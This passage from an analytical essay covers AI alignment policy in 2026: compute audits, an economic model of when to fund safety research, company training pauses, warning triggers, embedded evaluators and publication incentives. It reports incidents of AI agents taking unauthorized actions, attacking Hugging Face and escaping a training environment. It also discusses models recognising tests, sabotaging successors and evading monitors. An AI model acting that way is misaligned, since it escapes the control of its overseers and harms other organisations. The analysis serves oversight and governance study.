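1 − (1 − *f*)³⁰

If the share is 10%, the chance is about 96%. If the share is 2%, the chance is about 45% in one report, but close to 100% over a year of fortnightly reports. However, the company writes the descriptions, so it could describe a project to make models reason better as a study of whether models reason honestly, and a reader might not notice.

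A company could also run capability experiments on a partner's chips, or serve customers and then train its next model on the answers. Dean and Larsen acknowledge both problems, and that executives might lie or staff might deceive the executives. They want companies to report through a channel with legal consequences, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures. *Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily as a safety regulation*, an earlier proposal, recommends severe financial and criminal penalties for executives who underreport.

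Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough to tell whether capability research takes 64% of a company's compute or 19%. But if they mean 6% of all compute, the error would be too large to check a safety share of 4%. Such audits are therefore more useful for enforcing a limit on capability research than for showing that an alignment team got a small promised share.

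The same proposal includes such a limit. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect this to be enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel capability research as safety research. Dean and Larsen therefore count any work that improves capabilities at all as capability research, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much rather than too little, and suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if people can't agree on what it covers.

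This makes cheating harder, but it would cause a problem for Leike's plan. An automated alignment researcher is a very capable AI researcher, so much of the work of building one would fall under the cap. RLHF would probably have fallen under it too. A company that could use only 15% of its compute for all such work might cut the alignment part first, because the rest improves its products.

Requiring a minimum share for safety avoids that problem but can leave very little compute for capability research. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The safety share would be about six times what Dean and Larsen's imaginary company uses.

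The easiest way for a company to cheat on the 25% quota would be to waste the compute. It could have one model explain every neuron in another again and again, and learn almost nothing. An auditor could confirm that the chips ran a safety project, but not that the project was worth doing. A quota would work best once automated researchers can put that much compute to good use, though someone would still have to judge the results.

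Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether customers or capability researchers should give up compute for safety research. In his economic model, the answer depends on how much customers would gain from the more capable AI at the end of the race. If they would gain a lot, the company should take the compute from customers now, because this doesn't delay the better AI. If they would gain less, it should take some from capability research too. Gan also finds that little is lost by committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. This supports a pledge like OpenAI's, provided that someone can enforce it. But the Superalignment plan relies on safety research that does advance capabilities, so the exception applies to it.

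*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Unlike a compute target, a budget target counts salaries as well as chips, so it includes research that needs good people more than computers. But it is also easier to manipulate. A company could reach a third by moving its content moderators, lawyers and security staff into the safety budget, without hiring one more alignment researcher.

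None of these rules would make a company listen to bad news. An alignment team could get a third of the budget and find that the next model was dangerous, and the company could still release it. Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators addresses this more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company will bring in people from several independent organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. They will verify safety practices and report incidents, which would make it harder for executives to quietly ignore a warning.

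The evaluators would still need the company's permission to work there. The company could choose friendly organizations, define "incident" narrowly, or end the arrangement after an unwelcome report. A government could prevent this by requiring the company to give evaluators access and by giving someone outside the company the power to delay a release. Without such rules, the alignment team and the evaluators can warn the company, but its executives still decide whether to go ahead with a release.

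## Can the shift to alignment work come too late?

A company can take its alignment team's warnings seriously and still act on them too late. It might plan to move compute to alignment once dangerous systems are near, then find that they are nearer than it thought. Or it might supply the compute from the start, but the team might discover that its whole approach doesn't work only when there is no time left to try another. Supplying compute early directly addresses the danger of switching too late, but it helps with a failing approach only if the team also tests that approach early enough to abandon it.

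### The case for waiting

Each new model is a better researcher than the last. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. An alignment team that waits a year might therefore get far more research from each chip.

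Models are also getting better at deciding what to do next, though more slowly. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off course, and had Claude models suggest what to do instead. Another Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researchers had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

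A company that waits will also have more chips. Gan notes that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If a company's compute grows that fast, 5% of it a year from now will equal 20% of it today.

Finally, work on weak models may not carry over to strong ones. The method that Anthropic's agents found in April 2026 worked on small open models but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4. If this is typical, a team that starts early will spend much of its compute on results it can't use.

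### The case for starting early

A good method for detecting sabotage helps with every model a company trains after its alignment team develops the method. If the team develops it two years later than it could have, the company will have trained several models without it, and some of those models may have helped build their successors.

More compute also can't speed up everything. Anthropic found that once Claude was writing most of its code, human review became the bottleneck.

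If AI speeds up both alignment research and the arrival of dangerous systems, a team could have fewer chances to change its approach. Suppose it takes six months to find out whether an approach works, with five months of research that AI can speed up and one month of human review and long test runs that it can't. If dangerous systems are 18 months away, the team can try three approaches. If AI then makes the research ten times as fast and brings dangerous systems ten times closer, each approach takes a month and a half, but the team has less than two months, so it can try only one.

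Nobody knows how much time is left before superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people were reconsidering their forecasts that November after a report by the evaluator METR. If Paul Christiano is right that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, a team shouldn't rely on an approach that would take a year to fail.

Staff and habits also take time to build. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams and gave some of its pretraining researchers safeguard and security work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each group had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. A company can therefore move people quickly in an emergency, but security is an established profession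 with known methods. A product engineer who joins an alignment team won't know how to judge whether a model is hiding something.

### Gan's model of when to spend

Gan's economic model of safety compute also gives an answer about timing. It starts with a company that divides its compute in three:

- 50% for capability research
- 45% for serving customers
- 5% for safety research

The company's compute doubles every six months. If it keeps these shares, it needs 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Its speed along the way is:

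pace of capability = φ × (*x* × *K*)^*ε*

Here *K* is the company's total compute and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. φ is the research productivity of its current model, which Gan assumes will rise tenfold over the 18 months. The exponent *ε* is between 0 and 1, so each extra chip adds less than the one before.

Gan sets *ε* to one half, so the pace is proportional to the square root of research compute. If the company halves *x*, its research compute falls by 50%, but its pace falls by only 29%, to 1/√2 (about 0.71) of what it was. The 18 months become about 22 with growing compute, and would become 25.5 without that growth.

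Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces all later danger:

danger per month = danger without that knowledge × e^(−*S*)

Gan uses "danger" to mean the chance of permanently losing control of AI. With the starting 5% share of compute, safety research takes about eight months to halve that chance. Extra compute has diminishing returns here too, so doubling the share to 10% makes safety knowledge grow only about a fifth faster.

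Safety research is best done early in this model for two reasons. Research from the first month reduces the danger in every later month, while research from the 17th month can reduce it only at the very end. Customers also lose less if the company takes compute from them early, because it has fewer chips and weaker models then. Gan finds that the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should be highest at the start and then fall by at least 10% a month, as long as the shares don't reach any of the model's limits.

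Gan lets the company reduce its customers' service over the 18 months by 11.5%, or about two months' worth. With safety spending concentrated early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, even though capability research continues at full speed. Since the probability is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total danger over the whole period, *H* falls by nearly half, from 1.39 to about 0.71.

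Some of that improvement comes from spending more on safety rather than from spending early. For the same loss of service, the company could instead give safety a constant share of just under 15%. By Gan's equations, that would reduce the danger by about 43% in the last month and by less in earlier months, so the probability of catastrophe would still be about 55% or higher. So spending early accounts for at least about four of the 24 percentage points.

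The 75% is an assumption, which Gan took from a worked example based on the judgment of forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Gan used the same example to set the effectiveness of safety research, so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the 75% to 40%. Someone who expects little from a year of alignment research would get a much smaller drop. Gan also tried a starting probability of 25%, which fell to 14%. This is again a drop of nearly half, but only because Gan kept the same proportional benefit from the pause.

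Letting the company also slow its capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point. The gain is small because Gan limits how much service customers may lose, and slowing down uses up part of that limit by delaying better models. Slowing down helps more when the limit is higher.

### Does waiting still make sense?

Gan assumes that stronger models are ten times as productive at capability research but, in the main version, no more productive at safety research. This leaves out the best reason to wait, which is that stronger models might be better at safety research. But Gan also calculates what would change the conclusion. The company could have a reason to raise safety's share relative to customers' over time only if safety research became more than 3.16 times as productive over the 18 months, and that rise would also have to come quickly.

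Anthropic's code test suggests that a larger rise is possible for research whose results can be clearly scored. There is less reason to expect one for research that depends on judgment, where models are improving more slowly and people still have to check the work. So waiting makes the most sense for large automated searches for fixes, and much less for building tests, training staff or working out what to measure.

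In the main version, Gan also assumes that safety knowledge keeps its full value as models get stronger. The failed transfer to Sonnet 4 is evidence against this. But the fixes that Anthropic's agents found in August still worked on larger models, and Sonnet 5 found a way to improve a model slightly stronger than itself. Early research is more useful if the team tests its methods on larger models as it goes, because it can then drop those that fail.

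In Gan's main model, every month of safety research adds something useful, so a team can't discover after a year that it was on the wrong track. The model therefore covers the risk of moving compute too late but not the risk of learning too late that an approach has failed. Adding the second risk would strengthen the case for at least a modest early effort, since a failed experiment matters much less when there is time for another.

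Waiting also requires a lot of trust in the company. By the time dangerous systems are near, each chip will bring in more revenue and contribute more to capability research than it does today. A company that promises to switch later will have to make its largest sacrifice when it is most tempted to keep going, and OpenAI struggled to keep a much smaller promise in 2023.

### The slowdowns of 2026

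OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026, at first in response to problems. In early August, OpenAI paused some work on its upcoming Astra model after finding it much better at cybersecurity tasks than earlier models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that Astra might be able to find unknown software flaws and write attacks on them by itself.

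On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed a wider slowdown to its agents' attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on Astra models for two weeks and put later training runs on hold, according to *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment.

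Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces the pause to two incidents that became known in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 did things that nobody had authorized.

No incident prompted Anthropic's next delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

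In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project points out that Anthropic is delaying a training run without stopping its research. The company can keep improving its methods in the meantime, so the next run will start later but use better ones. The project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model makes this estimate slightly too low.

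Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capability research, and Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days at first. Both waits have a larger estimated effect than the training delay, if the company keeps to them throughout the period of rapid progress. The table includes separate estimates by Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*:

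| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | None |
| Wait 14 days with each new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| Wait 60 days or more with each new model | About 2 months later, and 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

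The two sets of estimates aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Gould and Bostock explain that a company would continue its research with its previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These measures give much less time than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might give in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that first called for a slowdown.

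A six-week delay could still do a lot for the one model that Anthropic is holding back. Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to find its best fix for an early version of Opus 4.8, and six weeks is long enough for 16 consecutive runs of that length. The delay is therefore useful to a team that already has working methods, but a team that needed a completely new approach would gain very little from it.

Some critics want a full stop. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that 85 was closer. A driver in thick fog can't tell how near the edge is, so the comparison is less fair if AI developers can see some warning signs before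 they reach it.

### Choosing the warning signs in advance

Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. In August, OpenAI's rules already required it to slow down if a model reached the critical level. That trigger worked fairly well, because OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence and delayed Astra's wider release. The attack on Hugging Face was a much worse trigger, because by then the agents had broken into another organization's systems.

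A company could also look for signs that alignment is falling behind before anything goes wrong:

- Monitors catch fewer planted faults in the new model than they caught in the last one.
- Fixes that worked on the last model stop working on the new one.
- The team needs longer to understand and repair a new fault than the company needs to train its next model.
- AI does more of the capability research each month, while people check a smaller share of it.

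Each sign needs a numerical threshold and a planned response. For example, a company could commit to moving half its capability compute to alignment if its monitors' detection rate for planted sabotage fell below 80%, and keeping it there until the rate recovered. By Gan's equation, capability research would continue at about 71% of its former speed. Outsiders could confirm the move if the company published how it used its compute.

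The number also has to leave enough time to act. If a repair would take six months, a sign that appears three months before the danger comes too late. A company should therefore accept some false alarms, because an unnecessary slowdown delays the company by weeks or months, while slowing down too late could be impossible to correct.

The alignment team also needs a trigger for changing its own approach. It could write down which result, by which date, would lead it to abandon its main method, and it could keep a small group working on a different one. Otherwise, researchers who have spent two years on an idea will be tempted to ask for one more experiment.

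The harder problem is following through once the trigger is met. At the time of the August slowdown, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules to keep up with new kinds of behavior in its models. That is reasonable after a surprise, but if executives can change a rule just as it begins to cost them money, researchers can't rely on it. Someone outside the company should therefore have to approve the change.

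### Why companies don't want to slow down alone

According to Amodei, American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead over its nearest rival loses half that lead if it pauses for six weeks, and falls three months behind if it pauses for six months. The rival can then build the dangerous system anyway, perhaps with less care. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but would rather keep going than be the only one to stop.

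More than a thousand employees of AI companies said much the same in July 2026. In their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warn that capabilities could soon advance faster than people can understand or control them, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One copy of the statement has 1,171 signatures, and a later one has 1,386.

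The signatories include Jan Leike, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Amodei, so the pressure evidently worries even the people who run the companies. They asked for the means to slow down later, but none of them promised to slow down now. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing these tools without waiting for the government. Ilya Sutskever added that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

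OpenAI made a more specific proposal on November 30, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people (*People must remain in control of the future*). The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Monitoring is already getting harder, so a strict version of this limit might apply soon.

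OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. The company calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". But Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Without those details, a company can't rely on the proposal to make its rivals slow down too. OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary because cautious companies otherwise fall behind, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

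Amodei is more hopeful about what one company can achieve by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good safety practices to attract the same staff and customers. He tells new employees to inform the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. This probably works for practices that require little sacrifice. It is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress, although both companies did pause some training in 2026 before any law required it.

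Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree most about how much time alignment needs. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". The project thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If China insisted on racing anyway, the project would want American companies to resume, but to go as slowly as they could without losing.

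## Would the results be published and used elsewhere?

Even if one company learns to align its systems in time, a rival could build a superintelligence without using the same methods. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it wrote, "We plan to share the fruits of this effort broadly", and called helping to align other developers' models an important part of its work.

Suppose four companies each build a superintelligence, and each has a 20% chance of losing control of it. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one company loses control is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. One company then finds a method that cuts the risk to 2%. If only that company uses it, the chance that someone loses control is still:

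1 − 0.98 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.50

If all four use it, the chance drops to:

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.08

So most of the benefit depends on the other three companies, unless the first aligned superintelligence could protect people from misaligned ones built later. A company relying on that would need to finish well before its rivals.

### What companies share and what they keep

The Superalignment team kept its promise fairly well while it existed. OpenAI published the weak-to-strong paper with code, and in December 2023 it joined Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in starting a $10 million grant program for outside researchers. After Anthropic's agents worked on the same problem, Wen and colleagues released the code, test environment, datasets and baseline methods, and reported that one of the agents' ideas had made no clear difference to a commercial model. Companies don't often publish such failures,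 though doing so could save rivals months of repeating them.

In August 2026 Anthropic released the software that runs its automated researchers, so that others could "use it to align their own models". A developer still needs a capable AI to do the research, and the agents in Anthropic's study ran on Claude.

Companies also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, reports that the company treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. A rival can learn from this which dangers to test for, but not how to train a similar model.

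AI companies usually keep their production training recipes secret. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a 0 on disclosing how it acquired the training data for its o3 model. OpenAI had named only broad sources, such as the public internet, its partners and its users. This secrecy makes alignment work harder to copy, because a model's behavior depends on the details of its training. A rival can learn from Leike's 2026 essay that one dataset made Claude better at recognizing tests, but would have to search its own data for anything similar.

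Outsiders rarely get to test unreleased models either. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, but only models that were already public, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with misuse, but that o3 was at least as well aligned as Claude overall. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Each company got a useful outside assessment without having to reveal how it trained its models.

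### Reasons to withhold

Some alignment methods also make models more capable, and RLHF is the best-known example. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. Publishing it gave every developer a way to make models follow instructions better, but probably also sped up the AI race. An automated alignment researcher would pose the same problem on a larger scale.

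Security is another reason not to publish. A detailed description of a monitor could help a hacker, or a future model trained on the description, avoid it. A published test can also become useless if developers train on it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps reserve questions for its AILuminate safety benchmark so that it can replace the old ones. It also describes a pilot in which Google can't see the evaluator's questions.

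Publishing can also create legal risks. If a company publishes a study of a dangerous fault and then sells the model anyway, someone harmed by the fault could use the study in court to show that the company knew about it. The company's lawyers would therefore have the most reason to object to publishing the faults that other developers most need to know about.

Finally, companies want to keep their commercial advantages. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its compute and training, is commercially sensitive. These motives are often hard to tell apart, because a company would keep a faster training method secret whether it feared a dangerous race or only wanted to stay ahead.

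These are good reasons to delay some publications and leave out certain details, but much weaker reasons to withhold a pure safety finding from other companies' safety teams, who could receive it in confidence.

### Restrictions on staff

In May 2024, the week the Superalignment team broke up, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. The company then dropped the clause and released most former employees from the promise, though they still couldn't disclose confidential information.

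In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had added more layers of review for research papers and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some of the staff thought the company had become reluctant to publish results that helped competitors or made Gemini look bad. DeepMind said that it was still committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

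A more serious dispute followed at OpenAI in the fall of 2026, when the company fired three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job." The third, Jasmine Wang, said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked.

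Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. In a joint letter, the three said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. But OpenAI told ABC News, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

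OpenAI hasn't published the details of the firings, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if the firings were justified, the remaining staff don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong, so some of them will probably share less with outside researchers than the rules allow.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

The three former employees worried that OpenAI would use their firings to justify giving outside auditors less access. In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic announced a similar plan. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16) named four organizations whose staff would work inside the company.

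Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models, shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), this couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also sabotage its successor while only the company's own staff are using it. The new assessors can therefore look at parts of training and internal use:

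| Assessor | What it will examine | What the public will get |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | Findings that OpenAI can ask to redact |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | One report, covering released models only |
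| Goodfire, an interpretability company | What happens inside a model during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI and each assessor first agree on a question, and OpenAI then provides the access it thinks the question requires. This can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant more, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

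OpenAI also controls many of the conversations. Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees can tell an assessor which questions it has failed to ask. OpenAI replied that assessors can request more interviews, that no standards exist for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

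If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, they first try to settle it between themselves. Transluce can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It can also take concerns directly to the committee. But the committee isn't fully independent of the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's restructuring, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, became the committee's chair in 2024, which makes it somewhat more independent.

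OpenAI sees the reports before publication and can ask for redactions. It also wants time to fix problems before the public reads about them, a principle it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which criminals could exploit, but if the fault is in training, rivals could repeat the mistake in the meantime. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

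OpenAI's protocols also include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually limit how soon people can move between an assessor and the company it assesses. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI provides its compute and workspace. Goodfire is a less obvious choice as an independent judge, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire turned the offer down, reportedly because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. Mowshowitz welcomes the program overall, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

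### What outsiders can learn from assessors

Anthropic gave METR employee-like access in October, so METR's results are the best guide to what OpenAI's program might produce. They show that an evaluator with such access will criticize a company. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had been just as willing to disagree when it had less access. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

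However, readers often have to trust the evaluator's conclusions without seeing the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe what kinds of evidence were missing. But METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have interpreted it differently, and outsiders can't check.

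This is still better than the terms METR had earlier in the year. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it didn't remove anything.

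OpenAI's program should let outsiders check a few specific safety claims through assessors they have reason to trust. For example, Apollo Research could say whether it found signs that training had rewarded models for working against their developers. Outsiders won't learn much about training runs the assessors didn't see, or about the unreleased models whose results Transluce can't publish. Apollo warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the assessments may achieve little if they have little influence on the company's decisions.

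An assessment also can't replace publishing the method, because a rival can't build OpenAI's monitors from a report that they work well.

### Would competitors use a published method?

Developers quickly adopt alignment methods that improve their products. After OpenAI explained in 2022 how it had trained InstructGPT, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) spread through the industry. Meta used it for Llama 2, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Customers preferred the results, so companies had reason to use RLHF even if they weren't worried about superintelligence.

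Some newer methods are also cheap enough for a rival to try. For example, the training examples that Claude Sonnet 5 used to improve an early Opus 4.8 came from simple templates or public datasets. But several methods that Anthropic's agents found seemed to make models worse at following instructions. A company might accept that drawback to fix a fault its customers complain about, but not to prevent one they would never notice.

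How much a method slows a company down matters a lot in a close race. A 5% slowdown would put the company about 18 days behind after a year, which many companies could accept, but a 25% slowdown would put it three months behind, which could be its entire lead. Keeping a model's reasoning readable could eventually put a company behind in this way, since models that reason silently may turn out to be more capable. Each company would then have a reason to abandon readable reasoning unless the others kept it too, which is why cross-company commitments like those Balesni worked on are important.

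A law could also make costly methods standard. MINT Research says that giving outsiders deep access is becoming a legal obligation, and Illinois has passed SB 315 with the support of AVERI, an auditing institute founded by former OpenAI adviser Miles Brundage. But requiring an audit is easier than requiring a particular alignment method, especially when experts disagree about which one works.

Open-weight developers are in some ways well placed to benefit. Anthropic's automated researchers worked mostly on small open models, including Alibaba's Qwen, so those developers could test the published methods on the same models. They may also have fewer safety researchers, and so more to gain from other people's work.

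But once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't stop users from training the alignment out. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained them for harmful uses to see how dangerous they could become, and asked METR to review the tests. According to METR (2025), OpenAI adopted nine of the 17 recommendations and at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent. That is a decent result for advice the company had asked for, but it also shows that a developer may not follow all the advice it gets.

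The harm from a few users removing a chatbot's safeguards may be tolerable, but a single user who removed those of an open-weight superintelligence might cause a catastrophe. A published alignment method would therefore protect people only if it survived determined retraining, or if developers agreed not to release the weights of such a system.
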